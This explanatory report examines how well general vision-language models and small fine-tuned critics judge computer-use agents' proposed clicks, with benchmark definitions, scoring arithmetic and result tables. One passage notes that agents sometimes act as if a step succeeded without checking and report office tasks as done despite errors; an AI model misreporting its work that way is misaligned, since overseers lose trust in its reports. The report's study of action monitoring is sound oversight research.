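# Why general-purpose multimodal models misjudge interface actions, and how small specialised critics compare

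## What it means to judge an interface action

A computer-use agent is a program that operates other software through its screen, much as a person does. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, receives a screenshot and chooses the next operation, such as clicking, typing or scrolling. Developers use these agents to fill in forms, test websites and compare prices in online shops. Agents make mistakes, so some developers add a second model to check each operation. In 2025, two research groups reported that a large general-purpose model checked operations poorly because it lacked knowledge of interfaces, and that a much smaller model trained for the job did better.

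An *interface action* here means one operation on a screen. The *agent* is the model that proposes such actions and carries them out through the software around it. A *judge* is any model that decides whether an interface action is right.

### From screenshot to click

Google's documentation for its Gemini models describes a four-step agent loop. The developer's application sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model returns a proposed action. The application carries out that action, then takes a new screenshot and sends it back to the model. The loop repeats until the task ends. Because the model only proposes each action, the action can be checked before the application carries it out.

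An action has a type from a fixed list, such as click, type, scroll, go back or finish. It may also have a target, which is a point on the screen, and text for the agent to type. In Google's format, a click on a search box might have the values x = 450 and y = 120, on a grid that runs from 0 to 999 in each direction. In a window 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high, the application turns this into a click 648 pixels from the left and 108 from the top. Google's recent models add a short statement of intent, but the coordinates don't identify the control underneath, so a judge has to find it on the screenshot.

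*Look Before You Leap* (Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a user who wants to rename an audio file to "my_audio". After completing four steps, the agent proposes clicking "Delete". The button exists and the app would respond, so the click is wrong only because of what the user asked for. The judge must catch the error before the click happens. Here it does, and it recommends the "Rename" button instead.

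### Why a second model checks

*Task-State Governance* (2026) sorts interface actions by whether and how they can be undone. Clearing a draft text field is reversible, because ordinary gestures restore the earlier state. A mistaken notification is "compensatable", because a second message can cancel it after it has gone out. Deleting an account archive or completing a payment is irreversible. Google advises developers not to use its tool for actions "where serious errors cannot be corrected".

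The screen often does not show whether a click on "Delete" will take effect at once or ask for confirmation first. *MobileGrail* (2026), a work on safety checks for phone agents, compares two buttons in Dropbox. "Delete link" opens a confirmation dialog before deleting anything, whereas "Share" takes effect as soon as the user has picked a recipient and pressed it. Such conventions can differ between apps and between versions of the same app. The agent's fifth step with the audio file may therefore destroy the file or only open a confirmation dialog. The judge should object either way, since neither outcome helps rename the file, but missing the error does much more harm if the file is destroyed.

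Lesser mistakes matter because they accumulate. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) points out that an uncaught error becomes the starting state of later steps. If an agent had a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, and could not repair mistakes, it would complete a 30-step task without error about 74 per cent of the time and a 300-step task about 5 per cent of the time. Both lengths are realistic. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test made up of long everyday and professional computer tasks, reports an average of more than 300 steps per task, compared with about 30 for its predecessor. The arithmetic is too pessimistic because real agents sometimes recover, but the agents in that test spent under 7 per cent of their budget on finding and repairing their own errors.

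An agent could in principle check its own actions, but Wanyan and colleagues argued in 2025 that vision-language models were poor at noticing their own errors. Much stronger agents still show traces of this weakness. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Computer use tool*, warns that Claude sometimes acts as if a step had succeeded without checking the result. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the best agents scored 98 per cent on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The few points that agents lost came mostly from misreading the page, and the agents usually still reported the work as done. One remedy is a separate judge, such as the "User Alignment Critic" that Google has described for its Chrome browser, which compares each proposed action with the user's stated goal before the action reaches the browser.

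### What goes into the judge and what comes out

The judge receives four things: the user's goal *g*, the history of earlier steps *h*, the current screen *o* and the proposed action *a*. It returns a verdict *v*, a reason *r* and, in some designs, a suggested correction *s*:

(*v*, *r*, *s*) = *M*(*g*, *h*, *o*, *a*)

Here *M* is the judge. *OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses this form without the correction and limits the verdict to Yes or No. Wanyan and colleagues include the correction and define the verdict as a score between 0 and 1, though in practice their judge answers "Correct" or "Incorrect".

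In the audio file example, *g* is the request to name the file "my_audio", *h* lists the four steps so far, *o* is the screenshot with its buttons, and *a* is a click on "Delete". The output should be "Incorrect", with the explanation that the click may remove the file and cannot rename it, and the correction "click Rename".

If any input is missing, the judgement can fail. Without the goal, the judge can't tell whether "Delete" is the right button. In another example from Wanyan and colleagues, the user wants one video, and the agent has already recorded it but proposes to press the record button again. The camera app looks ready to record, and only the list of earlier steps shows that the task is over. The judge also needs the position of the click in a form it can use. Wanyan and colleagues draw a translucent red circle on the screenshot at that point, and *A History-Aware Visually Grounded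 Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a red X. Wu and colleagues give the coordinates as text in their judge's instructions.

Wanyan and colleagues have their judge first describe the screen without regard to the user's request, then predict the action's most likely result, and only then argue for or against the action. Wu and colleagues ask for a free-form critique that ends in a single answer to the question "Does this action contribute to the completion of the task?"

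If the judge approves an action, the agent carries it out. If the judge objects, Wanyan and colleagues pass the reason and the correction back to the agent, which decides afresh, while Wu and colleagues have the agent propose again, up to three times. The judge's two possible errors therefore have different effects. When it wrongly approves a click on "Delete", the agent is no worse off than it would have been without a judge. Wrongly rejecting a click on "Rename" steers the agent away from the correct action and may also give it bad advice. So if an agent performs worse with a judge than alone, the cause must be mainly wrong objections and poor suggestions, not lax approvals.

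### Before the click or after it

All of this describes pre-execution judgement, in which the judge has only the current screen. In post-execution judgement, the judge also has the screen that resulted from the action. Wanyan and colleagues wrote instructions for both, with small differences. In the post-execution version, the judge skips the prediction step, because the action has already happened, and suggests a remedy instead of a better action. After a click on "Delete", such a judge might find a confirmation dialog on the screen and recommend "Cancel". It might instead find that the audio file has gone from the list, in which case its verdict would be correct but too late to prevent the deletion.

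A judge has more evidence after an action is executed than before. *VisCritic* (2026) judges after execution by default because it can then compare real screenshots from before and after the action. Its optional pre-execution mode needs another model to predict the next screen. The argument for judging beforehand is that some actions can't be undone, and undoing the others takes extra steps. A system can do both. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) pairs a judge of whether a proposed step makes sense with a judge of whether it was executed correctly.

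Newer tools complicate the timing. Anthropic's tool, for example, lets Claude return several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot request. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want human confirmation of consequential actions to put that check before each action in the batch. A click on "Delete" and a click on the confirmation button could arrive together, with a screenshot available only for the first.

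### One step, a whole attempt, or a choice among several

A judge can also assess a *trajectory*, the whole sequence of screens and actions in one attempt at a task. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test for judges of computer-use agents, labels whether each trajectory succeeded and, separately, whether each step was correct. An agent asked to rename a file might click "Delete", cancel the dialog that appears and then rename the file, so the trajectory succeeds despite a wrong step. It might also do every step correctly and still fail because the app doesn't save the new name. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) similarly separates how well the agent worked from whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

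Wu and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably label individual steps from an attempt's outcome, because successful attempts contain redundant steps and it is seldom clear which step caused a failure. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) objects to outcome-only tests on similar grounds and provides more than 67,000 human annotations of individual steps.

Judges also differ in whether they score one action on its own or rank several. Wu and colleagues chose scoring, because a judge that has to pick the better of two actions will pick one even when both are useless, such as "Delete" and "Share" when the task is to rename an audio file. Ranking still has an advantage, since a yes-or-no verdict treats all wrong actions alike. *Beyond Binary* (2026) sorts 36 possible actions on one page into four levels (optimal, suboptimal, distracting and unrelated), and its judge gives a continuous score that keeps them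 in that order. On such a scale, a roundabout way of renaming the file would score well above deleting it, whereas a strict yes-or-no judge might reject both.

### The claim of 2025 and its four premises

The dispute about general models is mostly about how well they judge single actions before those actions are executed. A *general model* here is a vision-language model that nobody has fine-tuned (trained further) to judge interface actions. A *specialised critic* is a model that researchers have fine-tuned for this, using actions labelled right or wrong. It usually has 3 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Both groups built their critic from the same *backbone* (starting model), the open 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both then compared their critic with GPT-4o, a widely used general model that OpenAI released in 2024, by having each model advise an agent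 as it worked.

Wanyan and colleagues report that GPT-4o sometimes misled the agent with inaccurate critiques and suggestions, "primarily due to its insufficient common-sense knowledge of the GUI" (graphical user interface). They found that it judged actions better after they were executed, and explain that judging beforehand requires predicting what the action will do, which GPT-4o lacked the common sense for. Wu and colleagues, working with a different agent on phone and desktop tasks, write that GPT-4o tended to lower the agent's performance "due to a lack of relevant knowledge", which led it to misjudge elements on the screen. In both studies the specialised critic raised the agent's success rate.

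The two findings are not equally strong. Wu and colleagues report a loss, but in Wanyan and colleagues' main experiment, the agent completed the same share of tasks with GPT-4o as its pre-execution judge as with no judge. Both groups suggested missing knowledge as an explanation after seeing their results, and neither ran an experiment to separate it from other causes. Wu and colleagues illustrate GPT-4o's failures with cases in which they say it hallucinated, but a model can hallucinate because it misreads a screen as well as because it doesn't know how apps behave.

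The claim is easier to test once it is split into four premises:

1. General models often misjudge interface actions.
2. The cause is missing knowledge of interfaces, meaning what controls do and what conventions apps follow.
3. Training on labelled actions supplies that knowledge.
4. Small trained critics therefore judge better than general models.

Frequent misjudgement, if it is real, could have causes other than missing knowledge. A judge might, for example, approve "Delete" for the audio file. If it can read the English label, it probably knows what deleting means. It may lack knowledge of the interface, such as what an unlabelled bin icon means or whether this particular app asks for confirmation. But it may also have thought the click landed on the neighbouring "Rename" button, or lost track of the earlier steps. Or it may tend to accept whatever action it receives, which this report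 calls *approval bias*. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work that found a strong bias of this kind in general models.

A rise in a critic's scores after training is similarly ambiguous. The training may have taught it how apps behave, or may instead have taught it to answer "No" more often or to recognise the kinds of error its makers put into the training data. Any of these would raise its score on a similar test.

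The original argument for small critics was partly about speed and cost, because Wanyan and colleagues considered closed commercial models too slow and too expensive to check every action in real time. A small critic could therefore be worth having even if it judged no better. Its advantage in accuracy also depends on the general model chosen for comparison. GPT-4o was already old when Wu and colleagues published in December 2025, and the newer GPT-5 scored about the same as their critic on their own test of single actions.

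## What counts as a valid action, and how judges are scored

Researchers score a judge by comparing its verdicts with interface actions already labelled right or wrong. Labelling is difficult because most screens offer several reasonable next steps, and a slow step can be hard to tell from a wrong one. Existing tests differ in which actions they count as valid, so the same verdict can be correct on one test and wrong on another.

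### Four clicks on a shopping page

*Beyond Binary* illustrates its four levels with the request "Buy a solid black sweater":

- **Optimal:** the most efficient action for the request, here "Buy Now".
- **Suboptimal:** an action that advances the task but adds needless steps, here "Add to Cart".
- **Semantic distractor:** an action that has to do with the request but does not advance it, here the cart icon.
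- **Unrelated error:** an action with no connection to the request, here "Back".

The levels depend on what the agent has already done. If the sweater is in the cart, clicking the cart icon becomes sensible. If the agent has opened a navy sweater's page by mistake, "Back" is probably the best choice.

A yes-or-no test has to split the four levels into valid and invalid. The natural place to split them is below "Add to Cart", since that action and the one above it both lead to a purchase. But Wanyan and colleagues also want a judge to stop wasteful steps. In one of their examples, the user wants Bluetooth on, and the agent swipes up to look for the Settings app. Their judge rejects the swipe because swiping down would reach a Bluetooth switch sooner. On the four-level scale the agent's swipe is suboptimal, so a judge that rejects it would lose marks on any test that counts suboptimal actions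 as valid.

Screens usually have several valid next actions. Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) collected the valid actions for 4,173 phone screens in *MobiBench* and found an average of 2.95 per screen. To book a flight, for instance, a user could tap "Search Flights", type a destination into the search bar or choose "Explore Trips". Two AI models proposed candidate actions, human annotators added and removed some, and three annotators then voted on each step.

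### Matching a recorded demonstration

The easiest way to label actions is to compare them with a recording. A person completes a task once, and an action counts as right if it matches what the person did at that step. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes this procedure for phone agents and reports both exact matches and looser matches on the type of action alone.

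Scoring against a single recording marks "Buy Now" as an error if the person pressed "Add to Cart". With an average of 2.95 valid actions per screen, an agent choosing among them at random would miss the recorded one about 66 per cent of the time. Real agents tend to choose the same routes as people, so they miss it less often, but Im and colleagues still found that this method understated an agent's performance by up to 16 percentage points. *ElderBench* (2026) reduces the problem by merging several people's recordings of a task into one map of screens and accepting any route on the map that reaches the end, but it still rejects valid routes that aren't on the map.

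Wanyan and colleagues started from recordings when they built GUI-Critic-Test, which has three parts:

- 656 actions from phone tasks whose instructions do not occur in their training data.
- 114 actions from six phone apps that are also new to the critic, including TikTok and Tripadvisor.
- 418 actions from websites.

The correct actions come from the recordings. To get negative examples, Wanyan and colleagues had open vision-language models choose an action on the same screens and kept the choices marked incorrect by fixed rules. They acknowledge that such rules also reject some correct actions, so they have GPT-4o judge every item and keep only those where it agrees with the label.

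Wanyan and colleagues write that they built the test with this pipeline and that people annotated all three parts by hand. GPT-4o, whose answers the filter uses, is also one of the models they tested. If the filter had run on the test items and the labels had stayed the same, GPT-4o should have agreed with nearly all of them, but it agreed with 62 to 68 per cent. Perhaps the filter was only for the training data, the annotators changed many labels afterwards, or GPT-4o answered differently the second time; the paper doesn't explain which. Any remaining effect of the filter probably helps GPT-4o, since the filter removes items on which GPT-4o disagrees with the label. The paper also doesn't give the share of valid actions, the number of annotators or how often they agreed.

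### Asking people whether the action helps

For their own test, OS-Critic Bench, Wu and colleagues had human experts judge whether each action advanced the task, instead of checking whether it matched the recorded one. The tasks and screenshots came from existing collections, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposed one action for each screen. The test contains 738 labelled actions: 438 on phones, 152 on desktop computers and 148 on the web.

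This removes the penalty on unusual routes, but every action comes from one fairly weak model. Both specialised critics from 2025 are built on that same model, and when it is tested without extra training, it judges its own proposals. Wu and colleagues criticise GUI-Critic-Test because its material is public and other models may have been trained on it. Their own tasks and screenshots are also public, although the proposed actions and labels are new.

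BBBench, the test in *Beyond Binary*, covers nearly everything an agent could do on a screen. It has 18,192 candidate actions on 591 phone screens, or about 31 per screen. The screens and some of the valid actions come from MobiBench. The other candidates are actions on the buttons, links and fields that software detected on each screen, and plausible mistakes a vision-language model made when asked to act.

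Three annotators label each candidate action. They first decide whether it advances the task. If it does, they judge how efficient it is, and if not, whether it is related to the request. If they disagree, the action is replayed on an emulated phone and a senior annotator decides. The final labels are 9 per cent optimal, 4 per cent suboptimal, 16 per cent semantic distractors and 72 per cent unrelated errors.

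Replaying a click shows what it does, but not always whether it counts as progress. One BBBench screen shows OpenAI's YouTube channel, and the task is to subscribe to it. The two optimal candidates are the "Subscribe" button and its edge. The six suboptimal ones include opening the channel's menu and tapping the channel's picture, because both eventually lead to a subscription. But the "Subscribe" button is already on the screen, so another team of annotators could reasonably have labelled both as distractors.

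### Labelling steps in hindsight

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels actions after the agent has carried them out. Its test, CUAStepBench, contains 278 trajectories from 177 applications, with a human label on each of the 5,634 steps. A step counts as wrong only if it harms the final result or a later step relies on its faulty outcome. A detour counts as correct if the agent recovers from it.

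Suppose the agent that should rename an audio file clicks "Delete", then cancels and renames the file. CUAStepBench counts the click as correct because it did no harm. An expert labelling for OS-Critic Bench would presumably call it wrong because it did nothing to rename the file. A pre-execution judge can't take into account whether the agent will later cancel, so labels assigned in hindsight are a poor measure of its judgement. They suit a judge that reviews the whole trajectory, like the one Wan and colleagues built.

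The trajectories are also harder than usual because Wan and colleagues selected them from a larger pool, keeping those for which an early version of their judge gave an uncertain verdict on whether the agent had succeeded.

### Accuracy, F1 and the judge that approves everything

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the labels. If a judge reviews five valid and five invalid actions, and approves four of the valid ones and two of the invalid ones, seven of its ten verdicts are right and its accuracy is 70 per cent.

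*F1* combines two other measures. *Precision* is the share of approved actions that are valid, here 4 of 6, or 67 per cent. *Recall* is the share of valid actions that the judge approves, here 4 of 5, or 80 per cent. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The judge in the example has an F1 of about 73 per cent. A judge that approves all ten actions has a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 67 per cent. A judge that rejects all ten has an F1 of zero. Both have an accuracy of 50 per cent. So on a balanced test, an F1 in the high sixties doesn't show that a judge can tell valid actions from invalid ones.

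Wu and colleagues state that OS-Critic Bench has equal numbers of valid and invalid actions. Their published scores show that this can be true of the whole test but not of its web part, if F1 treats valid actions as the positive class. On the web part, Wanyan and colleagues' critic judged 90 of 148 actions correctly and had an F1 of 72.9 per cent. To get that F1 with 58 errors, it must have correctly approved 78 actions, so at least 78 of the 148 are valid, slightly more than half. Another model, which rejected nearly everything, must have correctly rejected 51 actions, so at most 97 are valid. Applying the same calculation to the phone and desktop parts puts the valid share of the whole test between 47 and 56 per cent.

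The share of valid actions differs greatly between tests, and the F1 for blanket approval changes with it:

| Test | Labelled actions | Basis of the label | Share valid | F1 for approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Critic-Test | 1,188 | Recordings and fixed rules, plus human annotation | Not published | Unknown |
| OS-Critic Bench | 738 | Experts decide whether the action advances the task | 47–56% | 64–72% |
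| BBBench | 18,192 | Three annotators choose one of four levels | 12% | 22% |
| CUAStepBench | 5,634 | Human label given in hindsight | About 91% | About 95% |

The last column treats valid actions as the class to find. For CUAStepBench, Wan and colleagues instead compute F1 for the roughly 500 wrong steps. A judge that approves every step then gets an F1 of zero, even though its accuracy is 91 per cent. One that rejects every step gets an F1 of about 16 per cent. An F1 of 40 per cent on CUAStepBench may therefore reflect more skill than one of 67 per cent on OS-Critic Bench.

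A balanced test also makes a judge's objections look more reliable than they would be in use. If a judge catches 70 per cent of wrong actions but also rejects 30 per cent of valid ones, 70 per cent of its objections on a balanced test are justified. If the same judge checked 1,000 steps of an agent that is right 91 per cent of the time, as in CUAStepBench, it would catch 63 of the 90 wrong steps and reject 273 of the 910 valid ones. Only 19 per cent of its objections would then be justified, and it could easily make the agent worse.

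Accuracy scores are less certain when the test set is small. The new-apps part of GUI-Critic-Test has 114 items, so an accuracy of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. On OS-Critic Bench, which has 738 items, the margin at the same accuracy is about 3.5 points.

Wanyan and colleagues also score the corrections that the judge proposes. A second model decides whether each correction describes the recorded action, so a different correction that would work just as well may get no credit.

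### Measures for judges that give a score

Some judges return a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold above which an action passes. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on that choice. It is the probability that a randomly chosen valid action scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two valid actions score 0.9 and 0.6 and two invalid ones score 0.7 and 0.2. Three of the four valid–invalid pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Accuracy on the same scores would be 75 per cent with a threshold of 0.5 but only 50 per cent with a threshold of 0.65.

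*Beyond Binary* uses *pairwise preference accuracy*, which applies the same idea to neighbouring levels on one screen. Suppose a judge gives "Buy Now" (optimal) 9 points, "Add to Cart" (suboptimal) 6, the cart icon (distractor) 7 and "Back" (unrelated) 1. Its accuracy is 100 per cent on optimal against suboptimal and on distractor against unrelated, but 0 per cent on suboptimal against distractor, because it scores the cart icon above "Add to Cart". That last comparison is the one that separates valid actions from invalid ones.

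*Beyond Binary* also reports *NDCG* (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which grades a whole ranking. Each action has a value: 7 for optimal, 3 for suboptimal, 1 for a distractor and 0 for an unrelated error. The value is divided by log₂(*r* + 1), where *r* is the action's place in the ranking, so that high places count most. The sum is then divided by the sum for the perfect ranking. For the judge above, this gives:

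(7/1 + 1/1.58 + 3/2 + 0) / (7/1 + 3/1.58 + 1/2 + 0) = 9.13 / 9.39 = 0.97

A judge that instead swaps "Buy Now" and "Add to Cart", and gets the rest right, scores only 0.84. Yet both clicks lead to a purchase, whereas the first judge ranked an invalid action above a valid one. NDCG gives the most weight to first place, so it suits a system that always carries out the top-ranked action, but it is a weak guide to whether a judge can tell valid actions from invalid ones.

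### How many mistakes are really in the labels

When a judge disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong. Agreement rates between people give an idea of this risk, but Wanyan and colleagues, Wu and colleagues and *Beyond Binary* publish none for their tests. The best available figures come from related work.

Fleiss' kappa is a common measure of agreement between annotators. It is 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators judged whether each of 2,264 computer actions served the user's task and sorted those that did not into three types. Their kappa was 0.84. With two equally common labels, that would mean any two annotators agree about 92 per cent of the time. An earlier pass had removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on empty space, which may have made agreement easier.

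*GUI-Primitives* (2026) studied the simpler question of which of two marked areas on a screenshot an instruction refers to. Five annotators reached a kappa of 0.79 and found 11 of the 196 instructions too unclear to use. People therefore disagree somewhat even when they only have to identify the right control, without judging whether clicking it is a good idea.

Agreement is lower on hard cases. For CUAStepBench, an independent expert judged all 278 trajectories without seeing the labels and agreed with the final verdict on success or failure in 81 per cent of them. OpenAI's Codex agent had already flagged 51 labels as suspicious, and two annotators had corrected 12 and discarded 7 disputed cases. Wan and colleagues give no agreement figure for single steps.

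Automatic rule-based checks can be less reliable than a good judge. Wan and colleagues ran Codex on about 1,000 trajectories from another test, labelled by such checks. Codex disagreed with the labels on 71. A person who didn't know which verdicts came from Codex agreed with it on 48 of these, so about two-thirds of its apparent mistakes were errors in the labels.

That proportion does not apply to weaker judges. The 48 faulty labels affected only about 5 per cent of the trajectories, but they accounted for most of the disagreements because Codex made so few mistakes. If 10 per cent of a test's labels are wrong at random, a perfect judge would score 90 per cent, and a judge that is right 70 per cent of the time would score 66 per cent. For a perfect judge to score 66 per cent, about a third of the labels would have to be wrong, far more than the agreement figures suggest. Label errors are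 therefore unlikely to explain most of GPT-4o's misjudgements in 2025, when its accuracy on both GUI-Critic-Test and OS-Critic Bench was between 60 and 70 per cent. But they could reverse the order of two judges whose scores are only a few points apart.

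## How general models and small critics score on single actions

The two groups that trained critics in 2025 also tested general models on single actions, and their results are the most direct evidence on whether general models often misjudge interface actions. Wanyan and colleagues tested their critic, GUI-Critic-R1, on GUI-Critic-Test, and Wu and colleagues tested theirs, OS-Oracle-7B, on OS-Critic Bench. The conditions favour the critics, because each group built its own test and trained its critic on similar screens and in the same answer format.

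### New instructions, new apps and web pages

The table gives accuracy on the three parts of GUI-Critic-Test, with the number of correct verdicts in brackets.

| Judge | New instructions (656) | New apps (114) | Web pages (428) | All (1,198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 69.2% (454) | 58.8% (67) | 63.1% (270) | 66.0% (791) |
| GPT-4o | 66.0% (433) | 62.3% (71) | 68.5% (293) | 66.5% (797) |
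| Claude 3.5 | 67.3% (441) | 64.3% (73) | 65.6% (281) | 66.4% (795) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.8% (438) | 64.9% (74) | 62.9% (269) | 65.2% (781) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (backbone) | 54.9% (360) | 57.0% (65) | 59.1% (253) | 56.6% (678) |

Wanyan and colleagues report 418 web items, but nearly all their web percentages fit only a total of 428. In *Bel*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) also count 428 web items in the released data. Claude 3.5's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of items, so its counts are approximate.

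GUI-Critic-R1 leads GPT-4o by 21 items on new instructions but trails it by 4 on new apps and 23 on web pages. Over the whole test, the two are 6 items apart. All of these gaps could plausibly be due to chance. On new instructions, each score has a margin of error of about ±3.6 percentage points, and two judges would have to differ by about 33 items before chance became an unlikely explanation, or somewhat fewer if both tend to fail on the same items. The margin is about ±4.5 points on web pages and ±9 points on new apps, where all five judges are within 9 items of each other.

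The critic clearly improves on its own backbone on new instructions, with a gain of 94 items, but the gain shrinks to 17 on web pages and 2 on new apps. Wanyan and colleagues took most of their training data from AMEX, a collection of phone tasks. The new-instructions test also comes from AMEX, so the critic had already trained on similar screens. The web figure may also belong to a slightly different critic, because Wanyan and colleagues made two passes over the data in the first phase of training for the web test and one for the phone tests.

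GUI-Critic-R1 does better at proposing corrections. Its suggestion matched the recorded action on 52.4 per cent of the new-instructions items, against 40.5 per cent for GPT-4o and 43.1 per cent for the backbone. GPT-4o judges actions much better than the untrained backbone but suggests slightly worse corrections, and the same holds on the other two parts. However, Wanyan and colleagues used the same matching instructions to reward their critic during training and later to score suggestions, so the critic was trained for this measure.

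Bad judgement does not fully explain some of the lower scores. DeepSeek-VL2, an open model, gets only 10 per cent on the web part. Choosing between two answers at random would score far higher, so DeepSeek-VL2 probably failed to give a verdict in the required form on most items.

### A rule that ignores the screen

Fan and colleagues compared these scores with a rule based only on the type of action, such as click or scroll, which ignores the goal and the screen. This is a harder baseline than a coin toss, which would get 50 per cent. On new instructions, the rule gets 417 of 656 items right, or 63.6 per cent. That is 57 more items than the backbone, 16 fewer than GPT-4o and 37 fewer than GUI-Critic-R1.

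Such a rule can work because the valid actions come from recordings of people and the invalid ones from models' mistakes, and the two sources probably differ in how often they include scrolling, going back or stopping. GPT-4o was not trained on these labels, so its 66 per cent is more likely to come from judging the actions. GUI-Critic-R1's result is more open to doubt. Wanyan and colleagues built its training data in the same way as the test, so part of its 94-item gain could come from learning which types of action tend to be wrong.

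### Phones, desktops and the web

This shortcut should matter less on OS-Critic Bench, where one model proposed both the valid and the invalid actions and people labelled them. The general models tested there are also newer.

| Judge | Phone (438) | Desktop (152) | Web (148) | All (738) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.2% (303) | 73.7% (112) | 59.5% (88) | 68.2% (503) |
| OS-Oracle-7B | 70.8% (310) | 65.8% (100) | 62.2% (92) | 68.0% (502) |
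| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.3% (299) | 67.1% (102) | 66.2% (98) | 67.6% (499) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.3% (286) | 74.3% (113) | 64.2% (95) | 66.9% (494) |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% (275) | 63.8% (97) | 58.8% (87) | 62.2% (459) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.6% (270) | 59.9% (91) | 60.1% (89) | 61.0% (450) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (backbone) | 58.4% (256) | 61.2% (93) | 54.7% (81) | 58.3% (430) |

The scores of OS-Oracle-7B and GPT-5 differ by one item out of 738, and the top four judges are within nine items of each other. Each overall score has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so the test can't rank these four. It does show that OS-Oracle-7B judged better than GPT-4o, the general model both groups used as their adviser in live tasks, which got 43 fewer items right. But by the time Wu and colleagues published, three newer general models scored about as well as the small critic.

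The critic gains most over its backbone on phones, with 54 items compared with 11 on the web and 7 on desktops, and it has the highest phone score of any model tested. Wu and colleagues drew the phone items from the test portions of AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey, two collections of phone tasks that also supplied nearly half of their training examples. Shared sources can't fully explain the phone gain, because the desktop items also share a source, AgentNet, with more than 72,000 training examples, and the gain there is small. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 lead the critic on desktops by 13 and 12 items, which suggests they may be better there, but both leads are within the margin of error for that number of items.

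The tie between OS-Oracle-7B and GPT-5 hides different habits. Accuracy and F1 together determine how many actions of each kind a judge got right:

| Judge | Valid actions approved | Invalid actions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Oracle-7B | 316 | 186 |
| GPT-5 | 249 | 254 |
| GPT-4o | 288 | 171 |

If the test has 369 valid and 369 invalid actions, as Wu and colleagues' description implies, OS-Oracle-7B accepts half of the invalid actions and GPT-5 just under a third. OS-Oracle-7B wrongly rejects 14 per cent of the valid actions, GPT-4o 22 per cent and GPT-5 33 per cent. At these rates, if an agent would complete a 30-step task without a mistake, OS-Oracle-7B would interrupt it about four times, GPT-4o six or seven times and GPT-5 about ten times. Wrong objections can make an agent perform worse than it would alone, so OS-Oracle-7B may be the safer critic for a good agent. GPT-5 catches more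 errors, so a developer who mainly fears a mistake such as a deleted file would prefer it.

### What size alone buys

The comparisons so far can't isolate the effect of size, because the companies behind GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini don't publish how large their models are. The open Qwen models allow a cleaner comparison, because the same developer released small and large versions of each generation. On the whole of GUI-Critic-Test, Wanyan and colleagues' figures give:

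| Generation | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 53.1% (636) | 53.3% (639) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 56.6% (678) | 58.0% (695) |

Making the model ten times larger adds 3 correct verdicts in one generation and 17 in the other, both well within the margin of error. Moving to the next generation adds 42 at one size and 56 at the other. Training the 7-billion-parameter model as a critic adds 113, although most of that gain comes from the part of the test that most resembles the training data.

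Size seems to matter more when the judge can see what happened after the action. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists CUARewardBench scores for judging single steps after they are executed. Qwen2.5-VL gets 52.0 per cent with 7 billion parameters, 61.7 per cent with 32 billion and 60.1 per cent with 72 billion. The newer Qwen3-VL gets 71.4 per cent with 32 billion parameters and 69.4 per cent with 235 billion. With a second set of judging instructions, scores again rise up to 32 billion parameters but not beyond. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 346 steps, so differences of two points mean little, but the rise from 7 to 32 billion is probably real. Judging a step after execution involves comparing more screenshots, which the smallest models may struggle to do.

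Fan and colleagues used two Qwen3-VL models to choose among several actions proposed by an agent. For each of three agents, the 8-billion-parameter model led to slightly more correct steps than the 235-billion-parameter one. With the agent GUI-R1-3B, for example, 62.8 per cent of steps were correct using the smaller model and 62.5 per cent using the larger. The comparison is not quite fair to the larger model, because Fan and colleagues could read the smaller model's probability of answering "Yes" directly but had to ask the larger one for a number from 0 to 100. It gave exactly 95 for more than half of the actions, which left many ties.

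Size had little effect, which weakens the claim that general models misjudge actions because they lack knowledge of interfaces. Larger models generally retain more facts from their training data, so if forgotten facts about apps were the main trouble, the version of Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters should have judged clearly better than the one with 7 billion. The result fits better with a problem that greater size doesn't fix, such as misplacing the click or accepting whatever the agent proposes. But the training data of both models may have lacked the facts about apps, so the result doesn't rule out the explanation.

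### How poor the judgement is, and models of 2026

GPT-4o misjudged 34 per cent of the actions on GUI-Critic-Test and 38 per cent on OS-Critic Bench, where the best general models of 2025 still misjudged about 32 per cent. GPT-4o did better than guessing, since it got 459 of the 738 items on OS-Critic Bench right, and random answers would get about 369 right and almost never reach 459. But its score was only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect, and GPT-5's was a little over a third. Label errors are unlikely to explain most of the shortfall.

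General models were improving without any training as critics. GPT-5 scored 44 items higher than GPT-4o, with 28 of those items on phones, 15 on desktops and 1 on the web. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 20 items higher than the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

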